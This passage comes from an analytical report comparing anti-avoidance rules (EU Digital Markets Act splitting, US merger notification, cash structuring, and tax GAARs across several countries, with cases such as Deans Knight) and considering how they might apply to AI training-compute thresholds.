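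The European Commission says that it continuously assesses "any attempt of circumvention", but no public decision appears to rest on the ban on splitting. The closest cases involve companies that claimed they already had several services rather than one. Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* devotes a section to this practice. In 2023, for example, Apple argued that Safari was three different browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac. Only the iPhone version would have met the thresholds. The Commission rejected the argument because people use Safari for the same purpose on every device.

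The Commission needed only a definition of a single service, and did not have to show that Apple had divided anything to avoid the law. An equally clear definition of a single model would probably strengthen the AI Act more than a ban on splitting models, since a purpose clause is needed only when the definition fails.

### Devices for avoiding merger notification

US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before completing large mergers and acquisitions, then wait while officials review the deal. The lowest size threshold, which rises with the economy, was $126.4 million in 2025. To prevent companies from evading the threshold, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, 16 CFR 801.90, requires officials to disregard any transaction or other device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

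One of the rule's examples involves a chain of 20 hardware stores, each a separate corporation. The buyer and seller agree on a deal worth more than $50 million, the statutory threshold before annual adjustments. They write five contracts for $12 million each, all below the threshold, and transfer four stores a day for five days. Because the parties apparently divided the sale to avoid notification, the rule treats it as one purchase for $60 million.

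The duty to notify therefore applies from the beginning, and the parties broke the law if they closed the deal without notifying. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. In 1996 Sara Lee, a food and household-goods company, paid $3.1 million to settle a case about its purchase of shoe-care brands from Reckitt & Colman. The government alleged that Sara Lee had divided and valued the assets in a way meant to avoid notification. Because the case settled, no court ruled in it on how much of a deal's purpose has to be avoidance.

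The rule refers to "the purpose" of a device without saying whether it must be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. This matters because business decisions usually have several reasons. A buyer with a real commercial reason for closing in stages has a good defence, and its lawyers will know to record that reason in advance.

The FTC wrote 801.90 under a power from Congress to make rules "necessary and appropriate to carry out the purposes" of the notification law. New York's new AI office has a similar but narrower power to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions" of the RAISE Act "as needed". A regulation on divided training runs might fall within that power, because it would not change the threshold of 10^26 operations. The office could, for instance, specify when companies that train the same model one after another are acting in concert. A developer might challenge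 a broader rule that depended on motive, because the Act does not mention avoidance.

### Structuring cash and the *Ratzlaf* case

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the federal government. Under an aggregation rule, they must also combine transactions that they know one person made on the same day. People can get around this rule by using different banks or waiting until the next day.

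In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade the bank's reporting duty, which the statute, now 31 USC 5324, calls "structuring". The offence applies even if the money is legal and the customer lies to no one. Congress thus criminalised a form of avoidance, as that term is used above for AI developers.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 from playing blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him that the casino would have to report the cash but not a cashier's cheque. The casino sent an employee with him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000, he bought several cheques, each for less than that amount and each from a different bank.

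A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to prevent the reports and that he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that people may have innocent reasons for keeping a transaction small, so intending to avoid a report did not by itself show a guilty mind.

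Within nine months, Congress gave structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2015 after withdrawing $952,000 in amounts below $10,000, and was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

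The tax authorities have also used the offence against people whom Congress probably had little interest in punishing. They seized the bank accounts of small businesses that made frequent deposits under $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten of the cases it reviewed. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A pattern of amounts just below a threshold is evidence of avoidance, but a shop that takes in $9,000 a week and deposits it weekly can produce the same pattern without intending to avoid the rule.

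Showing that an AI developer knew the law would seldom be difficult, because developers have lawyers and know the threshold. Detecting avoidance would be harder. Banks see their customers' cash transactions and must report suspicious patterns, including apparent structuring. SB 1047 would have given operators of large computing clusters a similar role. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put no such duty on cloud companies.

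### Splitting compared with training less

| Law | Threshold | Purpose that officials must show | Consequence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13(1) | 45 million monthly end users, among others | Splitting a service in order to circumvent the thresholds | The Commission can designate the company anyway | No known decision |
| 16 CFR 801.90 | Deal size, $126.4 million in 2025 | Using a device to avoid notification | Officials ignore the device, and daily penalties can run from closing | Sara Lee settlement, 1996 |
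| 31 USC 5324 | $10,000 in cash | Structuring transactions to evade the bank's report | Up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases | Hastert conviction |

In all the main examples, somebody has divided something that is above the threshold. The social network has 60 million users, the buyer ends up with all 20 stores, and Ratzlaf had $100,000 in cash. If the buyer had bought only 16 stores for $48 million, the deal would have been below the threshold in substance too, and there would have been nothing for the merger rule to disregard.

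An AI clause modelled on these laws would work well against a developer that splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between two companies. It would not cover a developer that planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, cut the number to 15 trillion and made up the lost quality by distillation. That developer resembles the buyer with 16 stores, because its training run really did use only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To cover it, a clause would have to compare the run with the one the developer would otherwise have done, which is closer to what general anti-avoidance rules do in tax law.

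These rules differ mainly in when their consequences begin. Designation under the Digital Markets Act applies only from the decision onwards, so a company that splits its service gains time. The AI Act has the same weakness for models at or below 10^25 FLOP. Under the merger rule, the duty exists from the start and the penalties grow every day, so the parties gain nothing by delay. EU legislators could adopt an earlier start date for duties without making avoidance a crime. The Commission would still designate a model on its capabilities, and would consider motive only to decide whether the duties should run from the model's release. A provider that stayed below the threshold through efficient training would have duties only from the decision, while one that divided its training to escape the Act could be fined for the months between release and designation.

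## How general anti-avoidance rules work in tax law

The merger rule and the ban on splitting services each stop a particular manoeuvre. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) can also stop manoeuvres that the legislature did not foresee. It lets a tax authority deny the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the wording of the law but abuses its purpose, even if every step was legal and the taxpayer declared all of them. A GAAR usually has six parts:

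- an arrangement, which may be one transaction or a series
- a tax benefit, measured against what would otherwise have happened
- a purpose test, which leaves out transactions that people made for ordinary commercial or family reasons
- an abuse test, which separates acceptable tax planning from planning that defeats the point of the law
- a consequence, such as a recalculated tax bill or a penalty
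- procedural safeguards, such as rules on who has to prove what

### From court doctrines to statutes

Courts began developing general anti-avoidance rules before legislatures did. Evelyn Gregory owned an American company that held valuable shares in another. If her company had sold those shares and paid her the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she moved the shares into a new company under the rules for corporate reorganisations, dissolved it within days and sold the shares herself, which would have meant less tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute's words but held that what she did was not "the thing which the statute intended". The House of Lords reached a similar position in *Ramsay* (1981). A British farming company that had made a large capital gain bought a ready-made scheme whose steps cancelled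 each other out, leaving it with a loss for tax purposes but no comparable real loss. The Lords considered the steps together and found no loss to deduct.

Both decisions had to coexist with the older principle that everyone may arrange their affairs to owe less tax. The House of Lords applied that principle in the *Duke of Westminster* case of 1936, when it let a duke save tax by paying his gardener under a deed instead of as wages. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that a GAAR limits this freedom only where the planning is abusive.

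Legislatures wrote GAARs partly because the court doctrines were insecure. In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court refused to require a business purpose for every transaction, and Parliament enacted a GAAR four years later. British courts came to treat *Ramsay* as a method of interpretation, which is of little use when the wording is clear. In the United States, a trial court suggested in 2004 that judges had no authority to deny tax benefits to a transaction that complied with the tax code. Congress responded with the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*, which put the courts' "economic substance doctrine" into section 7701(o) of the code. The United States still has no GAAR by that name, but the doctrine serves much the same purpose.

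| Part | UK: Finance Act 2013, Part 5 | US: section 7701(o) | Canada: section 245, as amended in 2024 | Australia: Part IVA | EU: Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Any arrangements | Transaction or series | Transaction or series | Scheme | Arrangement or series |
| Benefit | Tax advantage | Income tax benefit | Tax reduced, avoided or deferred, or a larger refund | Compared with events without the scheme, or with a reasonable alternative | Corporate tax advantage |
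| Purpose | Tax was a main purpose | Taxpayer needs a substantial non-tax purpose | Tax was a main purpose | Tax was the dominant purpose | Tax was a main purpose |
| Abuse | "Double reasonableness" | Doctrine must be "relevant", and the taxpayer's economic position must change | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | No separate test | Defeats the law's purpose and is "not genuine" |
| Consequence | Just and reasonable adjustment, 60% penalty | Benefit denied, 20% or 40% penalty | Reasonable adjustment, 25% penalty unless disclosed | Benefit cancelled, penalty usually 50% or 25% | Arrangement ignored, penalties left to member states |
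| Safeguards | Outside panel gives an opinion, tax authority proves abuse | Relevance requirement | Government proves abuse | Advisory panel by administrative practice | Left mainly to member states |

### Linked steps

Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court treats linked steps as one transaction and taxes the result. In 2026 an American can give any one person up to $19,000 before the gifts count towards gift tax. Suppose a mother who wants to give her son $38,000 gives him $19,000 and gives another $19,000 to a friend, who passes it on to him the next day. Each gift is within the limit, but a court could ignore the friend and treat the mother as having given her son $38,000.

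American courts use three tests for this. The strictest is whether the friend had a binding commitment to pass on the money, so the mother could escape it by relying on an informal understanding. The second is whether she planned the end result from the start, and the third is whether the first step would have made sense without the later one. She would probably fail the second and third tests.

Under the doctrine, courts can combine the steps a taxpayer took, but they are generally unwilling to invent new ones. If the mother gives $19,000 in December and $19,000 in January, she stays within the limit because it applies to each year separately. Treating the gifts as parts of one plan would not change the years in which she made them.

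GAARs include the same idea in their definitions. Canada's "series of transactions" covers steps the parties arranged in advance with no practical likelihood that any would fail to happen. It also covers related transactions carried out because of the series, whether before or after it. If tax avoidance was the purpose of even one step, the whole series can satisfy the purpose test.

The Tenth Circuit's federal appeal decision in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (21 April 2026) shows why it matters whether a court judges a whole scheme or each step separately. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, planned four steps to exploit a mismatch in the 2017 US tax reform and carried them out over four days in December 2018. The first three created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, which the group used to shelter a $2.4 billion gain from the fourth, a sale to its own parent.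 It admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. But it argued that they included ordinary business choices, such as forming a company, that were exempt from the doctrine. The court judged the project as a whole, reasoning that advisers could otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary transaction in it.

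### What would otherwise have happened

A tax benefit is the difference between the tax due under the arrangement and the tax due under some alternative, called the counterfactual. Suppose a company sells shares through a scheme and owes no tax, when a direct sale would have led to a $50 million tax bill. The tax authority says the company would otherwise have sold directly, so the benefit is $50 million. The company replies that it would have kept the shares rather than pay that much. If the court agrees, the benefit is zero, because no tax would have been due on shares the company kept. The company's reply becomes more believable as the amount at stake rises, so the GAAR may fail in the largest cases.

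Australia had this problem in 2011, when its Full Federal Court accepted that RCI, a company in the James Hardie building-materials group, would not have gone ahead with a restructuring in the taxable form that the tax commissioner proposed. RCI would have abandoned, postponed or changed the plan instead, so there was no tax benefit. Parliament amended Part IVA, Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, in 2013. The commissioner can now remove the scheme and apply the law to the events that remain, or compare the scheme with a reasonable alternative that has the same substance and similar non-tax results. A court must ignore the tax cost of that alternative when choosing it, so the company in the example could no longer argue that $50 million was too much to pay.

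Some disputes about alternatives remained after the amendment. One concerned Australia's diverted profits tax, which is in Part IVA and uses the same test for a tax benefit. PepsiCo had let an Australian bottler use its brands without charging a separate royalty, while the bottler bought drink concentrate from a company that PepsiCo nominated. The commissioner argued that a reasonable alternative deal would have included a royalty, which Australia could tax. In August 2025 the High Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. The majority found that the bottler had paid for concentrate, so a deal in which it paid partly for the brands would have had a different substance.

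Other countries have had less trouble identifying the tax benefit, mainly because their disputes often concern a deduction the taxpayer has claimed on a return. The benefit is then fairly clear without considering what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. Canadian courts may also consider what "might reasonably have been carried out but for the existence of the tax benefit".

### How much tax purpose is too much

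Suppose a company reorganises 60% for commercial reasons and 40% to save tax, although motives can't be measured this exactly. The company is safe under Australia's dominant-purpose test but not in the UK or the EU, because saving tax was one of its main purposes. Canada used a primary-purpose test until the end of 2023, and the company would have been safe under that too. Section 245(3) of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), in the text current to June 2026, now covers a transaction unless saving tax was "not one of the main purposes". TaxPage, a Canadian tax law site, notes that valid commercial reasons alone therefore no longer protect a transaction.

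A low purpose threshold does less harm in the UK, Canada and the EU, because their rules apply to a transaction only if it is also abusive. Australia has no separate abuse test, though it protects certain choices that the tax law expressly offers, so its purpose test has to exclude most acceptable planning by itself. Australian law lists eight matters for judging purpose objectively, including the form and timing of the scheme and any real change in the taxpayer's finances.

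### Four ways to define abuse

The UK's test is the hardest for a tax authority to meet. Under section 207(2) of the *Finance Act 2013*, a tax arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. The judge decides whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, not whether the judge thinks it was. If two well-informed advisers could reasonably disagree about whether a scheme is reasonable, the taxpayer wins, even if the judge agrees with the adviser who objects to it.

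The judge has to consider all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the principles behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The Act also lists possible signs of abuse, such as deducting a loss much larger than the real one. An arrangement is less likely to be abusive if it follows an established practice that the tax authority, HMRC, had accepted.

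The UK deliberately kept the rule this narrow. In 2011, a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended that it cover only abusive schemes. In its consultation document, which TaxGuru reproduces, the government warned that a broader rule could compromise the certainty businesses need. The UK therefore accepted that the rule would not cover some aggressive tax planning.

In Canada, the test is whether the transaction frustrates the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions that the taxpayer used. A court first works out the reason for the provisions from their text, context and history, then compares the transaction's result with that reason. Since 2024, if a transaction is "significantly lacking in economic substance", that tends to indicate abuse. The statutory signs of such a lack include money that moves in a circle and an expected tax benefit larger than the expected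 non-tax profit. Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* notes that a lack of substance does not amount to abuse on its own.

The change may affect fewer cases than its length suggests. In the Canada Revenue Agency memorandum *2024-1008251I7 IC 88-2 and new GAAR*, Ton-That (2024) reviewed the agency's published examples and found that the amended rule changed none of their outcomes. But those examples were meant to be clear, so they are weak evidence about borderline cases.

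Article 6 of the EU directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that defeat the purpose of the applicable tax law and "are not genuine". An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The second condition reflects EU law on free movement, under which a member state generally cannot penalise a company for having a real business in a lower-tax country. Together, the two conditions resemble the Court of Justice's test in *Halifax*. The directive is a minimum standard for corporate tax, so member states may have stricter rules.

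In April 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted nearly identical words in another tax directive. Lithuania had denied a computer-games company, Nordcurrent, a tax exemption for dividends from its British subsidiary, which the tax authority regarded as artificial. The Court held that the authority had to show both artificiality and that a main purpose was to gain a tax advantage contrary to the directive's aims.

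The US statute sets a test of economic substance and does not mention abuse. Under section 7701(o)(1), a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. A taxpayer whose transaction fails either condition loses the tax benefit. But the test applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and the statute leaves courts to decide relevance as they did before 2010.

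American courts disagree about what relevance means. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the US Tax Court, in *Patel*, treated relevance as a separate question from the two-part test and answered it by looking at how earlier courts had treated the tax provision concerned. In *Liberty Global* the Tenth Circuit held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the trial court had made the word "relevant" redundant by applying the doctrine to anything that failed the two-part test. On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, although three of its twelve judges voted for a rehearing.

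Under the Tenth Circuit's approach, the relevance test works rather like Canada's abuse test, because a court has to ask what the legislature intended. Davis Polk's complaint that the decision gives little guidance on when the doctrine applies seems fair. Liberty Global did not argue on appeal that Congress had wanted its result, so the court never had to show how it would decide a case where Congress's intention was disputed.

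### Penalties and safeguards

Suppose a scheme saved $10 million in tax, or the same amount in local currency, and a court applied the GAAR. The taxpayer would owe the $10 million, and the penalty would depend on the country:

- In the UK it would be 6 million, although a taxpayer can avoid it by giving up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to the advisory panel.
- In the US it would be 2 million if the taxpayer had adequately disclosed the transaction, and 4 million otherwise.
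- In Canada it would be 2.5 million, or nothing if the taxpayer had disclosed the transaction under the reporting rules.
- In Australia it would usually be 5 million, or 2.5 million if the taxpayer's position was reasonably arguable.

The American penalty is strict liability, so acting in good faith on a lawyer's advice is no defence. The dispute over relevance therefore matters more, because a taxpayer who guesses wrong about an unclear doctrine must still pay. In *Patel*, which concerned payments to supposed insurance companies, the Tax Court upheld the 40% rate and ruled that disclosure must come with the tax return. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes a pending case, *Harty*, in which the IRS is seeking the 40% penalty from a taxpayer who relied on the default rule for instalment sales.

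Canada is more forgiving and imposes no penalty if the taxpayer could reasonably have relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction. The Government of Canada's *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024) added the penalty in June 2024. Until then, a taxpayer who lost a GAAR case generally owed only the tax and interest, so a company could try an abusive scheme knowing that, at worst, it would owe roughly what it would have owed anyway. The reduction for disclosure gives taxpayers a reason to tell the authority about a scheme early, when it can still warn others or ask Parliament to change the law.

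The UK has the most elaborate safeguard. Before HMRC can apply the GAAR in an ordinary case, it must give the taxpayer its reasons, allow 45 days for a reply and refer the dispute to an independent advisory panel. Three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. The opinion does not bind HMRC, but a court must take it into account. Under section 211 of the Act, HMRC must also prove in court that the arrangement was abusive and that its adjustments are just and reasonable. The panel suits a test about what reasonable people might think because its members come from outside HMRC.

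The process takes time, and HMRC could miss its deadline for changing a tax bill, so Part 10 of the Finance Act 2016 lets it make a provisional adjustment first. American taxpayers once had a similar safeguard within the IRS, whose examiners needed a senior executive's approval to raise the economic substance doctrine. According to *Codified Economic Substance* (Hodes and Silva, 2026), the IRS relaxed its procedures in 2022.

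### The *Deans Knight* case

By the end of 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a Canadian drug research company, was running out of cash. It had about C$90 million in unused losses, research expenses and tax credits, but no profits to set them against. A Canadian company may carry losses forward for 20 years, but section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act stops it from using them after someone acquires control, unless it continues the same or a similar business. "Control" here means *de jure* control, which normally requires enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board. A buyer therefore could not take control of Forbes and use its losses in another business.

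In 2008 Forbes made a deal with Matco, a venture capital firm:

1. Forbes became a subsidiary of a new parent company and moved all its assets and debts there, so that it was left with little except its tax losses and credits.
2. Matco paid about C$3 million for a debenture, a kind of loan, that it could convert into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares. Together these were 79% of the equity.
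3. Matco guaranteed the parent at least C$800,000 for the remaining shares, which had 65% of the votes. The parent did not have to sell them.
4. Matco had a year to find a new business for Forbes. Until then, Forbes could do almost nothing else without its consent.

Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to raise money from the public and buy high-yield debt. The fund manager used Forbes, renamed Deans Knight Income Corporation, instead of forming a new company. The offering raised just over C$100 million in March 2009. Matco converted its debenture before the offering closed and bought the parent's remaining shares in the company afterwards. By then the old shares were only about 5% of the company, so buying them did not give Matco a voting majority. Between 2009 and 2012, the company deducted nearly C$65 million of the old losses and other amounts from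 its new income. The government denied the deductions.

In the Supreme Court, everyone agreed that nobody had acquired *de jure* control, so section 111(5) did not apply on its wording. The GAAR's parts applied as follows.

**Arrangement.** The courts treated the steps as one series. This mattered because lending money, moving assets to a parent and selling shares to the public are each ordinary on their own.

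**Benefit.** The deductions reduced the company's tax. At an assumed rate of 25%, C$65 million of deductions would save about C$16 million. By the time of the Supreme Court appeal, the taxpayer no longer disputed that there was a benefit. Showing one could have been difficult, because Forbes would probably have had no investment income if the fund manager had used a new company, but the new company would then have earned that income with no old losses to deduct.

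**Purpose.** The Tax Court found that the main purpose was to turn the losses into money. Matco had promised about C$3.8 million, or four cents per dollar of tax losses and credits, and the contract adjusted that price if the losses and credits proved to be worth less.

**Abuse** was the only issue left for the Supreme Court. Justice Malcolm Rowe, writing for seven of the eight judges who decided the case, distinguished the means Parliament chose, *de jure* control, from its reason for acting. Parliament wanted to stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company to deduct its losses from another business's income for the benefit of new shareholders. After the deal, the company had new assets, new owners and a new business, and only its tax losses and credits remained from before.

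Rowe also found that Matco had gained the "functional equivalent" of control. The contract set the makeup of the board and stopped the directors from issuing shares, paying dividends or signing contracts without Matco's consent. Matco's managing director had bought 100 shares through a separate company so that the contract would not count as an agreement among all the shareholders, which could have given Matco *de jure* control. Forbes could refuse the new business that Matco proposed, but its parent would then lose the guaranteed C$800,000.

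The company lost its deductions. If the 2024 penalty had existed then, the company could have owed another 25% of the tax saved, or about C$4 million, unless it had disclosed the transactions to the government.

**Safeguards.** The taxpayer has to refute the government's assumption that there was a tax benefit and prove any genuine non-tax purpose, but the government has to show that the transaction was clearly abusive. Even with that requirement, the question was not easy to settle, and two higher courts disagreed with the Tax Court's finding that there was no abuse.

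### The dissent and legal certainty

Justice Suzanne Côté would have allowed the deductions. She argued that Parliament had deliberately used *de jure* control in section 111(5), although it used a broader test of practical influence elsewhere in the same Act. She reasoned that if Parliament leaves a foreseeable gap in a carefully written anti-avoidance provision, it probably does so on purpose, and relying on the gap is not abuse. She also objected to treating a contract as equivalent to majority ownership, because a shareholder's votes are part of how a company is governed, while a contract gives only a right to sue. She thought the majority's approach would invite "unbounded judicial discretion".

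The majority replied that Parliament had a good practical reason to choose *de jure* control, which is a clear test and catches few harmless deals. That choice does not mean Parliament approved of every deal that avoided *de jure* control. Rowe contrasted the case with *Alta Energy* (2021), in which the Court refused to apply the GAAR to a company using a tax treaty with Luxembourg. There, Canada had knowingly given up some tax to attract foreign investment. By contrast, Parliament had never accepted trading in company losses and had repeatedly extended its rules against it.

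On certainty, the majority observed that GAAR cases usually involve well-advised parties who can judge the risk. The company's prospectus had warned that the government might successfully challenge the losses. But the warning also shows that the company knew the answer was uncertain, and that uncertainty was part of Côté's complaint. The Tax Court had described the purpose of section 111(5) in terms of "effective control", and the Court of Appeal in terms of "actual control". The Supreme Court rejected both descriptions because they turned the purpose into a new legal test. It also said that some deals short of *de jure* control would not be abusive, but did not say where the line falls.

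Ding argues in *Blurred Lines* (2023) that the decision leads towards a "results-driven" GAAR, while Lanthier welcomes it in *Deans Knight* as a better balance. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that a taxpayer who achieves the functional equivalent of a forbidden result should expect the GAAR to apply. The majority was probably right about this company, because almost everything section 111(5) was meant to prevent had happened. Côté's objection is stronger for a less extreme deal, such as one in which an investor buys 45% of the votes, gets a veto over major decisions and keeps half the old business.

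The case might have ended differently under the other rules. In the UK, the taxpayer could have cited the judges who found no abuse as evidence that reasonable people could regard the deal as reasonable. Under the US doctrine, it could have argued that raising and investing C$100 million meaningfully changed its economic position. A test based only on economic substance can miss a transaction that is commercially real but produces a result the law was meant to prevent.

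### General and specific rules together

A specific anti-avoidance rule, such as the wash-sale rule, targets one known technique and, like other precise rules, is easy to plan around. Canada's Parliament spent years closing one loophole after another, and each new provision made the Income Tax Act longer and sometimes opened another loophole. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was C$1.2 billion below the first forecasts, which officials attributed mainly to the unexpected use of old losses. When Parliament enacted the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 1988, it also repealed some specific rules that it thought the GAAR would make unnecessary.

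Canadian courts first interpret the specific rule in the normal way, and if it applies, the government doesn't need the GAAR. In *Deans Knight*, the government first relied on a rule that treats a right to buy shares as control if the taxpayer acquired that right to avoid section 111(5). The Tax Court rejected this argument because Matco had no right to buy the parent's remaining shares, so the government had to rely on the GAAR. The Supreme Court held that a detailed specific rule doesn't prevent the GAAR from applying, and noted that taxpayers had often abused such rules.

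A better specific rule would have reduced the need for a general one. Section 382 of the US tax code limits a company's use of old losses if its main shareholders' stakes rise by more than 50 percentage points, measured by value, within about three years, even if nobody acquires control. A public offering that left the old shares worth only 5% of the company would probably have triggered the limit, whatever the contract with Matco said. Companies can still stay below the 50-point threshold, but it is a more direct measure of the ownership change legislators were worried about than a majority of votes is.

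A general rule can also make up for a procedural mistake in issuing a specific one, as it did in *Liberty Global*. The US Treasury saw the mismatch in the 2017 reform and issued a regulation in 2019 to close it, effective from the start of 2018. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not first asked for public comments. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine and won. However, a regulator that can always fall back on a general rule has less reason to get its specific rules right.

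Relying on the general rule was also slow. Liberty Global carried out its plan in 2018 and lost its appeal in 2026. Forbes and Matco signed their agreement in 2008, and the Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the losses were not deductible.

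## What the record of tax anti-avoidance rules shows

A GAAR can raise revenue by defeating schemes that taxpayers have already carried out, or by deterring new ones. Court results measure only the first effect, and not very well. Economists measure the second by comparing how much tax companies pay before and after a country adopts or strengthens a GAAR.

### Results in the UK, Canada and Australia

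The UK's advisory panel has seldom sided with taxpayers. Tax Adviser's *Management of taxes* (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived employment schemes. Nearly all appear to have gone against the taxpayer. One exception is HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022), on the repayment of a loan between a company and one of its owners. HMRC cites it as an example of arrangements that "may not be abusive". The panel's recent opinions are more varied, and include one on inheritance tax (30 January 2026) and one on people who had enabled a scheme for disguising pay (29 July 2026).

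The number of opinions does not show how many taxpayers lost. HMRC can ask for one opinion on an arrangement that several people used (GAAR Advisory Panel, *Procedures for dealing with referred cases*, 2020), and it publishes an opinion only if it can keep the taxpayer anonymous (HMRC, *Tax avoidance*, 2017).

Canada has better data. Its tax agency refers possible cases to an internal committee. Between 1988 and September 2013, the committee decided that the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) applied in 897 of 1,163 cases, or 77%, according to International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. Only 54 cases had gone through the courts by then. The agency's figures in Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) can also be compared before and after *Canada Trustco* (2005), where the Supreme Court first explained how to apply the rule. Osler's *Current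 assessing trends* makes a similar comparison around *Oxford Properties*, an appeal the government won in 2018.

| Canadian GAAR cases | Government's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 files before *Canada Trustco* | 38% | Knowledge Bureau |
| 31 files from *Canada Trustco* to June 2013 | 58% | Knowledge Bureau |
| 54 cases, 1988 to September 2013 | 52% | International Tax Review |
| Before *Oxford Properties* | About 45% | Osler |
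| After *Oxford Properties*, Tax Court | 63% | Osler |
| After *Oxford Properties*, Federal Court of Appeal | 86% | Osler |

The government's results have improved, although the comparison around *Canada Trustco* rests on only 52 files. The GAAR has also done better in court than the older argument that a transaction was a sham, meaning that its documents misstated the real deal. The government won a third of 27 sham cases, according to Canadian Tax Focus' *Is sham a successful argument for the Crown?*

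Osler's *A new era for the Canadian GAAR* (2023) gives a different count, with about 24 government losses against more than 1,300 GAAR assessments. The losses are less than 2% of the assessments, but most of those assessments never reached a judge. The count also conflicts with the agency's own, in which taxpayers had won 26 files by 2013, perhaps because one counts final judgments and the other counts individual files.

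There seems to be no comparable total for Part IVA, Australia's GAAR, but the tax commissioner has lost several recent cases. Lebsanft and Gard, in *Full Court of Australia rules against Commissioner on anti-avoidance claims*, list losses in *Mylan*, *Minerva* and *Hicks*, which the Full Federal Court decided in December 2025. The one win they list, *Merchant*, was under appeal. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) think the losses cast doubt on whether the commissioner can enforce the rule. Marks (2025) surveyed the 2024 decisions and concluded that taxpayers who have a commercial story are getting better at telling it. This is a predictable weakness of a purpose test, because the taxpayer writes most of the evidence.

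### Schemes that never reach court

When both sides can see who will win, the likely loser usually gives up or settles, so the courts mostly get the uncertain cases. A success rate near 50% in court therefore does not mean that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) fails half the time.

Suppose advisers think up 100 abusive schemes in a year. Because of the GAAR, 80 clients drop the idea, and another 15 give up the tax benefit when an auditor objects. The other five go to court, where the government wins two cases. Its success rate in court is 40%, but the rule has stopped 97 of the 100 schemes. Now suppose the GAAR deters nobody, auditors miss 95 schemes, and the government again wins two of the five cases that go to court. Its success rate is still 40%, but the rule has stopped only two schemes.

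Tax authorities also choose their cases. The *2015 case review* (2016) attributes the Australian Taxation Office's high success rate, across all kinds of tax case, partly to its decisions about which disputes to settle. Court statistics also wouldn't show whether a GAAR had deterred people from acceptable transactions.

### What companies paid after a GAAR

The broadest study of companies' behaviour is Cowx and Kerr's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2024). It compared the change in companies' tax avoidance in each country that adopted or strengthened a GAAR with the change over the same period in countries that had not just reformed theirs. Avoidance fell most among companies that had avoided the most tax beforehand, and it fell more where the taxpayer had the burden of proof.

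Cowx and Kerr's January 2020 draft covered companies in 17 countries between 1998 and 2017. It measured avoidance by the effective tax rate, a company's reported tax expense divided by its profit before tax. This rate rose by at least two percentage points after a GAAR reform, so a company with $100 million in profit would report at least $2 million more tax. The draft used a simpler method than the published paper, whose estimate may differ.

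That figure calls for some caution. The main sample had no companies from countries without a GAAR and left out the United States, though the draft reports that adding them did not change the main result. A bigger problem is that the sample covers thousands of companies but only 17 national reforms. If a government tightened its audits in the same year, the method could attribute the effect of the audits to the GAAR. The draft also treats companies in the same country as largely independent, which probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

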